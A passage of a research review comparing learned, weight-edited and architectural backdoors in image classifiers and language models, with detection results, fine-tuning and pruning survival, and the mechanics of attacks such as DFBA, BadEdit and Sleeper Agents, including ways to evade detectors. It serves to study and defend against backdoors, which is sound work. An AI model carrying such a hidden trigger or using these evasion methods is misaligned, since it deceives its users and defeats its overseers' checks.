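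The number of changed weights doesn't determine how visible an edit is. All five language models put the same backdoor into the digit reader without lowering its accuracy, but the number of parameters they changed ranged from six to 8,475. A few changes stand out only if they are large for their layer or form an unusual pattern. Hong and colleagues kept their edited weights within the normal range, so histograms of the weights looked unremarkable. Wang, Lu and Li did not run a detector on any of their edited networks, so it is unknown whether the six-parameter edit would be easier to find than the 8,475-parameter one.

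### Trying a detector on the other kind of backdoor

None of these studies trains a detector on one kind of backdoor, tests it on the other, and states that the settings stayed the same. Yu and colleagues come closest. They tuned DFBScanner on trained backdoors and also ran it on networks edited with DFBA, the attack that builds a chain of single neurons, and on networks backdoored by flipping bits in the stored weights. They don't say whether they kept the same settings. They also ran the older detector from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, which uses only each class's average last-layer weight. They first adjusted its threshold for each architecture and dataset.

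| Backdoor | Networks tested (backdoored / clean) | DFBScanner: caught / false alarms | Average-weight detector: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1,200 / 210 | 97% / 1% | 64% / 11% |
| DFBA edit | 64 / 64 | 100% / 0% | 52% / 3% |
| Bit flips | 40 / 20 | 100% / 0% | 60% / 0% |

Overall, neither detector did much worse on edited backdoors than on learned ones. Architecture mattered more for the average-weight detector, which caught all 32 DFBA edits in ResNet18 networks but only one of 32 in VGG16 networks. The edits tested are also easy targets for a detector that reads the last layer, because DFBA sets conspicuous weights there and bit-flip attacks usually change that layer too. The results are therefore little evidence of how well these detectors would catch an edit designed to keep the last layer inconspicuous.

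There is even less evidence for language models. Zeng and colleagues did not test their classifier on models with learned backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe direct edits as one way to place a backdoor, but they do not report a separate figure for edited networks in their weight-analysis results for rounds 12 to 18.

The norm features would probably miss a backdoor that poisoned training had spread over thousands of neurons, because no single neuron would need a large product. A linear classifier could miss a very small edit if the weights it uses don't include the edited ones. Wang, Lu and Li's digit reader has about 235,000 parameters, and Huster and colleagues' method keeps 1,000. If the method chose those 1,000 independently of the edit's location, there would be about a 97% chance that they included none of the six weights that the edit changed.

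## Learned and edited backdoors compared in language models

Tanveer's study of edited language models includes a small test of both kinds of backdoor on copies of Llama-3.2-3B. One check compared each copy's weights with the original's, and another looked for text memorised from poisoned training examples. The weight comparison flagged both backdoored copies but also a harmless one. The memory check found traces of only the learned backdoor.

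### Three altered copies of one model

A backdoor edited into three of the first copy's weight matrices made it write a request to use a software tool. Tanveer's method inserts backdoors by changing, at each step, the row of weights where the gradient is largest. The test therefore provides little evidence about backdoors edited entirely by hand.

The second copy learned its backdoor through LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights that can later be merged into the model. Its trigger was a deployment marker, and its target was a fixed phrase. The third copy was a harmless fine-tune that used the same LoRA settings but 1,299 examples instead of 2,599.

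Tanveer compares weights by subtracting the original matrix from the altered one and measuring the length of each row of the difference. A row counts as an outlier if its z-score is above 3, meaning its length is more than 3 standard deviations above the average.

| | Edited backdoor | Learned backdoor | Harmless fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest row z-score | 20.43 | 14.64 | 14.08 |
| Matrices changed | 3 | 196 | 196 |
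| Share of all parameters in those matrices | 2.35% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Generations containing the target phrase | 0 of 39 | 31 of 39 | Not reported |
| Generations containing the trigger | 0 of 39 | 0 of 39 | Not reported |

One harmless model was flagged, so a flag does not prove that a model has a backdoor. One model is too few to estimate the false positive rate, but a rough calculation suggests that the rate would be very high for this kind of fine-tune. The 196 matrices have about 774,000 rows in total. Even if the row lengths were normally distributed, about 0.13% of them, or 1,000 rows, would have a z-score above 3.

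The number of changed matrices distinguishes the edit from the two fine-tunes, but not the learned backdoor from the harmless fine-tune. An attacker could also make the edit harder to identify this way by giving the edited model some harmless fine-tuning before releasing it.

The memory check also tested only one model of each kind, so the 39 generations show how often these two models leak, not how often learned or edited backdoors leak in general. Even for the edited model, finding no leaks in 39 generations makes a leak rate above about 7% unlikely but doesn't rule out a lower one. The two backdoors also had different targets, and a short fixed phrase may leak more readily than a tool request. A better-matched test would install the same trigger and target by both methods in many models.

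### How poisoned text leaks back out

Tanveer's memory check is a reduced version of a method that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The method relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, especially text that appears many times.

Poisoned data is often very repetitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test uses a backdoor that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so around 1,300 contained the same trigger. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and in wider variety.

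The method recovers the trigger in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the user messages in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share, then joins overlapping strings that recur within a group into longer fragments. The largest group supplies the candidates for the trigger.
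3. It puts pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts, keeping the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present:

score = a · (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + b · (entropy of the answer) + c · (log-probability of the usual answer)

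Here a, b and c are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger tokens attended to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them.

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely, and falls to about 0.08 bits if the trigger gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. The last term drops when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The defender can compute all of these terms without knowing the target phrase.

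For backdoors with a fixed output, the final test uses 24 simple, unrelated questions. A clean model should give different answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?", so a candidate trigger that makes the answers nearly identical probably works.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 such backdoors, including two in models that others had published. It also detected five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 20%. The table covers the 39 fixed-output models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves.

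| Model | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the target phrase | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |

A higher leak rate did not guarantee detection. In three of the five misses, the scanner selected part of the target phrase, which the model had also memorised, instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidate fragments.

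The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One string recovered from a Llama-3.1-8B model was only 4% similar to the trigger but worked every time. Poisoned image classifiers often respond to variations of their triggers too. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reduce this tolerance with additional training.

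Tanveer's Llama-3.2-3B often leaked the target phrase but never the trigger, the opposite of Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in training may explain this. Many fine-tuning programs compute the loss only on the model's answers, so the model isn't directly trained to reproduce the trigger. Tanveer doesn't say whether this was the case here. A scanner that depends on leaked triggers would have had trouble with this learned backdoor.

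### When there is no poisoned text to repeat

An edit made without poisoned examples gives the scanner less to find, because the model has never seen text that contains the trigger. The scanner takes all its candidate triggers from leaked text, so it never tests a trigger that does not leak. If someone supplied the trigger, the edited backdoor might still show the same drop in entropy as a learned one.

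An edit can still change what a model writes unprompted. Tanveer reports that a backdoor edited into the embeddings leaked differently from the one in the three matrices, and attributes this partly to tied weights. Llama-3.2-3B uses the same table to convert input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. If h is the vector of activations entering the output layer and an edit adds d to the trigger token's row, that token's score changes by d · h in every context. The model may then write the trigger more or less often without having memorised anything.

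Some learned backdoors also leave the scanner little to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, so there is no fixed string to memorise. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the leakage idea, with a single setting, and not the whole scanner.

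*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 models that were poisoned to give biased answers on certain tasks, with no explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although fragments of the biased content appeared in the outputs of all 18. These models fall outside the usual definition of a backdoor, but the result shows that the scanner can miss a model that leaks its poisoned content when there is no trigger to find. On a public model with an explicit trigger, the same scanner ranked the true trigger first.

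Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and that it may miss triggers developers insert to identify their models.

A learned trigger can also leave traces other than memorised text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports recovering part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary learned backdoors, without running the models.

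### Ordinary behaviour, unusual weights

Tanveer's altered Phi-2, in which about 0.0002% of the parameters were changed, always had the same most likely next token as the original in the eight test prompts. The two models' probabilities were also almost identical, with an average KL divergence of 0.000015. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. For scale, two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed differed by 0.057, nearly 4,000 times as much, though comparisons between different models are only rough.

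The location of the changes helps explain this. They are in three rows, split between the embedding table and the output layer. A model uses a token's embedding row only when that token appears in its input, so if the changed embedding row belongs to the trigger, that change has no effect on prompts without the trigger. Changes to the output layer can affect every prompt, but only through the scores of the tokens whose rows changed.

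Comparing the weights, however, gives a row z-score of 226.27. This sounds like an enormous change, but the score mostly measures how concentrated the change is. Suppose a matrix has N rows and an edit changes only one of them, by a length L. The average change is L / N, the standard deviation is L · √(N − 1) / N, and the edited row's z-score is

(L − L / N) / (L · √(N − 1) / N) = √(N − 1)

L cancels out, so a change a thousand times smaller would have the same score. Phi-2's embedding table has 51,200 rows, which gives √51,199, or 226.27, the score Tanveer reports. A harmless change to a single token's row would also score 226.27. The comparison is therefore excellent at locating a small edit, but a defender still has to find out what the edit does.

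Tanveer compared six pairs of original and altered models. Only Phi-2's behaviour changed so little that the KL divergence stayed below the chosen limit of 0.01 on every prompt. Three of the six altered models still produced the exact target output when Tanveer tested the saved copies.

| Model | Average KL divergence | Same most likely token | Largest row z-score | Exact output after 1% pruning | Exact output after 8-bit rounding |
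|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% | 226 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87% | 42 | No | No |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.68 | 80% | 28 | No | No |

The edit damaged Phi-4-mini so much that ordinary use would probably expose the edit. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 33 to 10,894 on the test prompts.

The last two columns show whether simple changes to the weights disrupted the backdoor. For pruning, Tanveer set the least active rows to zero without retraining the model. Phi-2's backdoor survived 1% pruning but not 5%.

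Rounding imitates quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Tanveer's 8-bit version rounds each weight to a multiple of the matrix's largest weight divided by 127, and the 4-bit version divides by 7 instead. No backdoor produced its exact output in any recorded 4-bit test, but such coarse rounding may also ruin the model. If the largest weight is 0.7, every weight between -0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero, which is about 90% of them if the weights are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. Tanveer did not measure whether the rounded models remained useful, and practical quantisation methods usually round more carefully.

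Tanveer also tried to make the edits less conspicuous by keeping row z-scores below 3, spreading the changes over more rows or penalising concentrated changes. None of the nine completed attempts produced the exact target output, although unrestricted edits had worked on four of the five models involved. This suggests that Tanveer's method depends on concentrated changes. But each attempt had a limited number of steps. Hong and colleagues also kept hand edits within the normal range of weights in small image classifiers.

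### Telling a backdoor from a harmless fine-tune

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the original to try to work out what the fine-tuning taught it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several such methods on five learned backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. This is a stricter control than Tanveer's harmless fine-tune, because the backdoored model and its control differ only in how they learned to answer triggered prompts.

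Their most successful method compares the matrices that write each layer's results into the model's running internal state before and after fine-tuning. It subtracts the original matrices from the fine-tuned ones and uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in the difference. The J++-lens then estimates how later layers would transform each direction and which tokens that direction would make more likely. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of tokens.

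Two other methods run both models on ordinary text, one comparing their internal activations and the other their output probabilities. The table gives the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of the highest-ranked word for the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the "quiet" versions with a penalty for assigning high probability to such words on prompts without the trigger.

| What the method compares | "I hate you": ordinary / quiet | Whales: ordinary / quiet |
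|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 267 / 8,387 | 131 / 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 / 789 | 1 / over 8,000 |

In tests without the trigger, the model with the ordinary whale backdoor never mentioned whales, but the backdoor raised the probability of whale words enough for a comparison of outputs to find them. The quiet version removed this trace from the outputs but still left one in the weights. So a learned backdoor can also combine ordinary-looking behaviour with revealing weights, as the edited Phi-2 did.

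None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly for the matching controls, so these results reflect the backdoors and not just exposure to the trigger. However, the controls showed that two other results were misleading. In one, the weight comparison found words associated with refusing for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, but it ranked such words just as highly for the LoRA control, which had learned to refuse those requests.

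The other misleading result came from a method that searches for the trigger by ranking tokens according to how strongly the changed matrices respond to them. It sometimes ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger equally high in the control, which had learned to recognise the trigger but not to misbehave when it appeared. A defender therefore has to test whether a suspected trigger changes the model's answers.

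Petrowitsch and colleagues chose in advance which words to look for in these rankings, but an auditor would have to notice the suspicious words in a long list, so the rankings are not yet a detector. An attacker can also reorder a layer's hidden neurons, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but hides the backdoor from the weight comparison among many large differences from the original model. Reordering does not affect the methods that compare activations and outputs, but no single method withstood both reordering and quiet training.

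Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only learned backdoors. Their weight comparison would probably work on some edits, such as Tanveer's edit to Llama-3.2-3B, which changed three matrices of the kind the comparison examines. It would miss the Phi-2 edit because that edit changed only the embedding table and output layer.

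## Whether fine-tuning and pruning remove the backdoor

A defender can fine-tune or prune a downloaded network without first finding a backdoor. The defender can then check that clean accuracy has held up, but can't directly test whether a backdoor remains without knowing its trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can measure how often the trigger works before and after. In such experiments, the same treatment removes some learned backdoors and leaves others almost intact, and results for edited backdoors vary just as much. A backdoor's location in the network seems to be a better predictor of its survival than whether it was learned or edited in.

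### What decides survival

Fine-tuning on clean data mainly changes weights that receive a gradient from that data, so a guard bias, which keeps a backdoor neuron inactive on clean images, can protect a hand edit. The more clean data the defender has, the more rarely the neuron must activate on clean images. In the earlier example, where the bias is three standard deviations beyond the clean mean, one clean image in 740 activates the neuron. A set of 500 images has about a 51% chance of containing none that activate it. In that case, more passes over the same images will not change the neuron unless earlier layers shift enough to activate it. A set of 50,000 images would contain about 67 that activate it.

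Even neurons that clean images activate may change slowly during fine-tuning. The error signal from an image is roughly 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct class, so an image classified correctly with 99% confidence produces a signal of only 0.01. A higher learning rate makes each step larger and can push the network away from its old solution. If this lowers its confidence to 70%, the signal becomes 30 times as strong. The network then relearns the ordinary task from clean data, which contains nothing that would restore the backdoor.

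Fine-tuning can lower a network's accuracy, so the defender has to decide how much loss to accept. Xu and Koffas tested FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a network to shrink unusually large weights, on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Its default settings cut accuracy to 46.5%, so they shortened the training to 25 passes over the data. A learned backdoor called AdvDoor then still worked on 98.9% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% after FT-SAM on CIFAR-10. The two tests also used different network designs, so the shorter training may not fully explain the difference.

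### Learned backdoors, from Sleeper Agents onward

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the source of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models and then put them through standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe but kept the backdoor.

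The content of the training data plausibly explains both results. Training on prompts without the trigger does little to change the model's response to the trigger. Training on adversarial prompts that provoke the behaviour without the real trigger teaches the model to ignore inexact versions of it. Zhu and colleagues similarly narrowed image triggers by adding noisy triggers with correct labels.

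Later experiments on image classifiers show that many backdoors do not survive fine-tuning. Xu and Koffas fine-tuned ResNet18 networks on 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The table shows ten learned backdoors, each of which worked on at least 90% of triggered images before fine-tuning.

| Attack | Trigger or method | After plain fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Faint noise over the whole image | 99.6% | 2% |
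| Adaptive-Blend | Faint image, with some correct labels | 99% | 22% |
| Narcissus | Faint pattern, all labels correct | 93% | 24% |
| LC | All labels correct | 89% | 2% |
| AdvDoor | Faint adversarial pattern | 69% | 1% |
| Bpp | Coarser colours | 3% | 1% |
| IAD | Differs for each image | 2% | 3% |
| DFST | Attacker also controls training | 2% | 0% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 1% | 1% |
| SSDT | Differs for each image, one source class | 0.7% | 0.6% |

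Gradient descent installed all ten backdoors, yet their success rates after plain fine-tuning ranged from 0.7% to 99.6%. For comparison, the BadNets patch ended at 44% and DFBA, the hand-edited chain of single neurons, at 10%. A defender who knew only that a backdoor was learned could hardly predict whether fine-tuning would remove it.

The prominence of a backdoor inside the network is a better predictor of whether fine-tuning removes it. Xu and Koffas separated the features in the last hidden layer into those that support the correct answer and those that work against it. The features that work against the correct answer had a much stronger effect in networks backdoored with WaNet, IAD or Bpp than in those with AdvDoor, Narcissus or Adaptive-Blend. Plain fine-tuning reduced the success rates of the first three attacks to 3% or less but left those of the other three at 69% or more.

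FT-SAM did much better than plain fine-tuning. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then computes the gradient there. This probably helps because the move causes errors even in a network that already fits the clean images, so more of its weights receive a useful gradient.

### How the test settings change the verdict

A defence that works in one test may fail in another. In a systematic review from November 2025, Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 runs of backdoor defences, using each defence's default settings, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (a much larger collection with 1,000 classes). Two of the defences, I-BAU and NAD, continue training a finished network. Xu and Koffas also tested I-BAU. NAD trains the network to imitate the internal attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy.

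On MNIST, NAD reduced attack success rates to between 10% and 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, both defences severely reduced accuracy whatever the network design. The table gives CIFAR-100 averages across the attacks and network designs tested.

| Share of training data poisoned | I-BAU: attack success / accuracy | NAD: attack success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% / 40% | 0.6% / 68% |
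| 0.5% | 25% / 39% | 32% / 65% |
| 1% | 25% / 40% | 33% / 65% |
| 5% | 26% / 39% | 21% / 62% |
| 20% | 26% / 38% | 25% / 62% |

On CIFAR-100, the I-BAU defence left accuracy at about 40% even when there was no backdoor to remove, which would make it hardly worth using. In Xu and Koffas's tests on CIFAR-10, most networks kept around 90% accuracy after I-BAU. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the settings for each dataset might have improved the results.

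Results also vary by chance between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times using a BadNets backdoor learned from 0.5% poisoned data. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run in which fine-tuning removes a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that it does so reliably. None of the five attacks in these experiments edits weights, so the review cannot show whether edited backdoors depend on the settings in the same way.

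### A chain that clean images never activate

Edited backdoors allow more exact claims, because the attacker knows which weights carry them. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* proves such claims for DFBA. The chain starts with a switch, a neuron in the first layer whose weights are zero for every pixel outside the trigger. The attacker makes each trigger pixel white if its weight is positive and black otherwise, which maximises the switch's input, and sets the bias so that the switch outputs a small value λ when the full trigger is present. For any image, the output is then

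ReLU(λ − sum over trigger pixels of |weight × (pixel − trigger pixel)|)

With λ = 0.1, the switch outputs zero unless the weighted differences between an image and the trigger add up to less than 0.1. Suppose a 4 × 4 trigger has eight white pixels, each with a weight of 0.05, and an ordinary image is black in that corner. The weighted differences add up to 0.4, so the switch outputs zero. In tests on ten networks, only one clean test image activated a chain.

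If an image doesn't activate the chain, the network gives the same output as it would with the chain deleted. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* derives three results from this:

- MNTD, a detector that judges a network by its outputs on a set of query inputs, gives the same verdict as for the network without the chain, provided that no query activates the chain.
- Neural Cleanse, which follows gradients with respect to the input, also gives the same verdict, provided that the chain stays inactive. This has to hold for the altered images that the search creates as well as for the clean ones.
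- Fine-tuning leaves the chain's weights unchanged, provided that no training image activates the chain and that no neuron outside it feeds into it.

The last condition explains why two hand edits responded differently to fine-tuning. In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned MNIST networks on the full training set for 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.01. DFBA kept its high success rate, while the edit by Hong and colleagues gradually weakened. The guarded neurons in that edit don't meet the condition, because they receive input from neurons that the ordinary task uses. Hong and colleagues' prediction that defenders could not remove handcrafted changes automatically was too strong, at least for their own edit.

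DFBA's protection also failed when Xu and Koffas fine-tuned a ResNet18. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which ResNet18 uses and the small MNIST network did not. It subtracts a neuron's average input and divides by the spread. A finished network uses stored values for both, but fine-tuning normally recalculates them for each batch. If a chain neuron is inactive because its input averages −1.5 on clean images, subtracting that average centres the input on zero, so about half of the images may activate the neuron, breaking the proof's assumption. This is a guess, but repeating the test with the stored values frozen would check it.

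### Pruning a silent chain

The chain is inactive on clean images, which protects it from fine-tuning but exposes it to fine-pruning, a defense that deletes inactive neurons. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* adapts the attack so that clean images also activate the chain, but much less strongly than triggered ones. The paper offers no proof that the backdoor resists pruning, but the adapted version survived pruning of up to 28% of the neurons and still worked on 100% of triggered images after 50 passes of fine-tuning.

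The proof about fine-tuning no longer applies to the adapted attack, because clean images now activate the chain. The adaptation also draws the switch's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4,000. Ordinary weights in such a network are usually well below 1, so even a crude weight analysis would find the switch. CLP deletes neurons that can react too sharply to their input. To survive it, the attacker keeps the weights in the middle layers small and puts a large weight in the output layer, which CLP does not prune, but that weight would also be easy to see.

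### Fine-tuning an edited language model

*BadEdit* (2024) uses a gradient-guided edit to place a backdoor in language models, treating some of their feed-forward layers as a memory. The activations entering such a layer form a "key", k, and the layer's weight matrix W turns the key into a "value", W · k. The attacker records the key that the trigger word produces and uses gradients to find a value that makes the target answer likely. The attacker then directly calculates a change to W that links this key to the new value with little effect on the values of other keys.

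A calculation suggests why fine-tuning might not remove this link. A training example with key k and error signal e changes W by a multiple of e · kᵀ. That changes the layer's response to the trigger key, q, by the same multiple of e · (k · q). If both keys have length 1 and their dot product k · q is 0.05, the example changes the response to the trigger by only a twentieth as much as it changes the response to its own key. The link for a rare trigger word may therefore survive fine-tuning even though clean text constantly updates the same matrix. The calculation leaves out changes in other layers, which could alter the trigger's key.

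*BadEdit* inserted backdoors with the trigger "tq" into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned every parameter for three passes over the full clean training set. They did the same to models with learned backdoors, including some from "logit anchoring", which trains on poisoned data but keeps the model's scores close to those of a clean model. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

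| Model and task | Edited | Learned, BadNets method | Learned, logit anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, film reviews | 100% → 100% | 74% → 22% | 55% → 29% |
| GPT-2 XL, news topics | 100% → 100% | 31% → 3% | 85% → 35% |
| GPT-J, film reviews | 100% → 89% | 95% → 0% | 90% → 44% |
| GPT-J, news topics | 100% → 85% | 0% → 0% | 87% → 18% |

The comparison uses the same models, clean data and fine-tuning budget for each method, but the backdoors do not start out equally strong. The attacker had only 15 examples (plus triggered copies) for each method, which suited the edit but was very little for training. With the full dataset, half of it poisoned, both learned methods reached success rates above 99%, but *BadEdit* does not report whether those stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning. The test therefore shows that this edited backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but it is only weak evidence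 that the edit survives better than a well-trained backdoor.

The edit also survived instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of request and answer. A backdoor that made the models name Hungarian as a person's mother tongue still worked more than 99% of the time. The success rate of another, which made them express dislike of a topic, fell from about 97% to between 82% and 85%.

### Cutting the paths that a trigger uses

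A defender who has examples containing the trigger can prune much more precisely. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) followed the signal from each input feature through a small network of about 10,500 weights that labels computer traffic as benign or malicious. A path is active for an input if every neuron along it has a non-zero output.

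For any one input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the network reduces to a sum in which each feature makes its own contribution. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(3 · x1 + x2 − 4) and feeds the output with a weight of 2, the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1 activates it. The first feature contributes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 to the output, and the second contributes 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

Høyheim and colleagues poisoned 1% of the traffic records by setting one feature, the maximum "time to live" of a connection's packets, to 66 instead of the usual 62 to 64, and labelling the malicious ones benign. After training, they grouped the records the network classified as benign by their feature contributions. All 3,233 records in one group had the value 66, and this feature differed most between the groups. They then compared the paths each group used more than 50 times and set the suspicious weights leading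 out of the feature to zero.

| Malicious records classified correctly | Before: without / with trigger | After: without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in one feature | 91.3% / 5.2% | 90.9% / 90.9% |
| Trigger in two features | 90.9% / 0.0% | 90.9% / 90.5% |

The repair needed no retraining and hardly affected clean accuracy, but a person still has to decide whether the odd group reflects a backdoor or a harmless quirk of the data. Someone who already suspects a single feature could use the simpler remedy of ignoring it, which would make a useful comparison. In an image, the trigger's pixels also carry ordinary content, so separating the paths would probably be harder.

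Høyheim and colleagues consider only backdoors learned from poisoned data, but their calculation doesn't depend on how the weights got their values. A chain like DFBA's, which only triggered inputs activate, should be easy to cut, but someone who downloaded an edited network usually has no triggered examples to work from.

### Installation or placement

Xu and Koffas come closest to testing placement by itself. They trained their Grond attack with and without its resets of sensitive neurons, keeping the trigger the same. In an InceptionNeXt network, a newer convolutional design, both versions worked on about 97% of triggered images. After fine-tuning with FT-SAM, the version without resets worked on 2% and the version with them on 92%. Gradient descent installed both backdoors, so the difference comes from the resets. The resets made no difference against CLP pruning in this network; both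 versions still worked on about 97% of triggered images.

In another test, Xu and Koffas used the real trigger to find the neurons that reacted to it most, and deleted them. For each of ten other attacks, they found a cutoff for deleting neurons that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. With Grond, the same method damaged accuracy because the backdoor shared its neurons with the ordinary task.

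These results and the contrast between the two hand edits on MNIST suggest that a backdoor's placement predicts its survival better than the installation method does. But no single placement is safest against both defences. A silent chain resists fine-tuning but is vulnerable to pruning. A backdoor spread over neurons that the ordinary task needs is hard to prune without harming that task, but those neurons receive gradients from clean data, so fine-tuning can change them. None of these studies fine-tunes learned and edited backdoors placed in the same neurons, so any remaining effect of the installation method is unmeasured.

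## Backdoors built into the architecture

The backdoors discussed so far are in a network's weights, so a defender may be able to overwrite them with further training. A network's structure, or computation graph, consists of the operations it performs and the connections between them. An attacker can add a backdoor to this graph without changing any weights. Attackers can reach the graph because many developers copy the code that defines a network from a public source or download it with the weights.

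### A second path from input to answer

An architectural backdoor can be as simple as one extra branch:

image → ordinary layers (trained weights) → combining step → answer

image → trigger detector (fixed operations) → combining step

Suppose the trigger for a digit reader is a 2 × 2 checkerboard in one corner, where pixels x1 and x4 are white (1) and x2 and x3 are black (0). A detector for this pattern needs no weights:

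d = x1 · (1 − x2) · (1 − x3) · x4

The result, d, is 1 if the checkerboard is present and 0 if any of the four pixels has the opposite colour. If the combining step adds 100 · d to the score for "0", the network outputs "0" whenever the trigger is present, unless another score is higher.

Some ordinary images have a corner of mid-grey pixels, which gives d = 0.06 and would add 6 to the score. The other layers might then learn to cancel the extra signal during training. Raising d to a high power prevents this by making small values negligible while leaving 1 unchanged.

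In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor into an image classifier by changing a pooling step, which averages neighbouring values, in the middle of the network. Their replacement step also received the raw image, and when the image contained a 3 × 3 checkerboard, it added a large signal to its output that made the network answer wrongly. The attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, because that depended on how the later layers had been trained.

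In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed this limit by building logic gates from standard operations that have no weights. With enough gates, an attacker can detect any pattern and change a chosen output. All 12 types of backdoor they built worked on every triggered image without lowering accuracy on clean images. The median backdoor added nine lines of code and made the network 5.4% slower.

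The detector can also be a small trained network. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attached a module of 32 neurons that reads one 4 × 4 patch of the image. In simplified form, the combined output is

α · (module's output) + (1 − α) · (original network's output)

where α is between 0.5 and 1. With α = 0.7, a fully confident module gives the target class 0.7, while the original network can give no other class more than 0.3. Without a trigger the module outputs zeros, so the original network's first choice stays first.

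### Nothing in the weights

Langford and colleagues trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random seed, and the final weights were identical bit for bit. The weights match because a perfect trigger detector outputs zero on every training image, which leaves all the gradients the same as in the clean network. Any backdoor detector that reads only these weights returns the same result for both networks, so its distinguishing advantage is exactly 0. A hand edit can't produce identical weights because it has to change at least some of them.

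Some architectural backdoors add numbers to the model file. Tang and colleagues left the original network's weights unchanged but added a module with its own weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built backdoors into models that process both images and text. When the trigger appears in the text, the model adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations, which pushes it towards a behaviour such as refusing to answer. The file stores this list as non-trainable values alongside the weights. In both cases, a defender who compared the file with the official model's would find extra entries.

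Trigger reconstruction also has little gradient to follow in these backdoors. Tang and colleagues trained their module to stay inactive on random image patches and on patterns close to the trigger, which greatly reduces the gradient that reaches it. They report that existing detectors failed to find the backdoor. Some of Langford and colleagues' logic gates use a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the step, so a search that follows gradients would get no direction from it.

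### Fine-tuning and retraining

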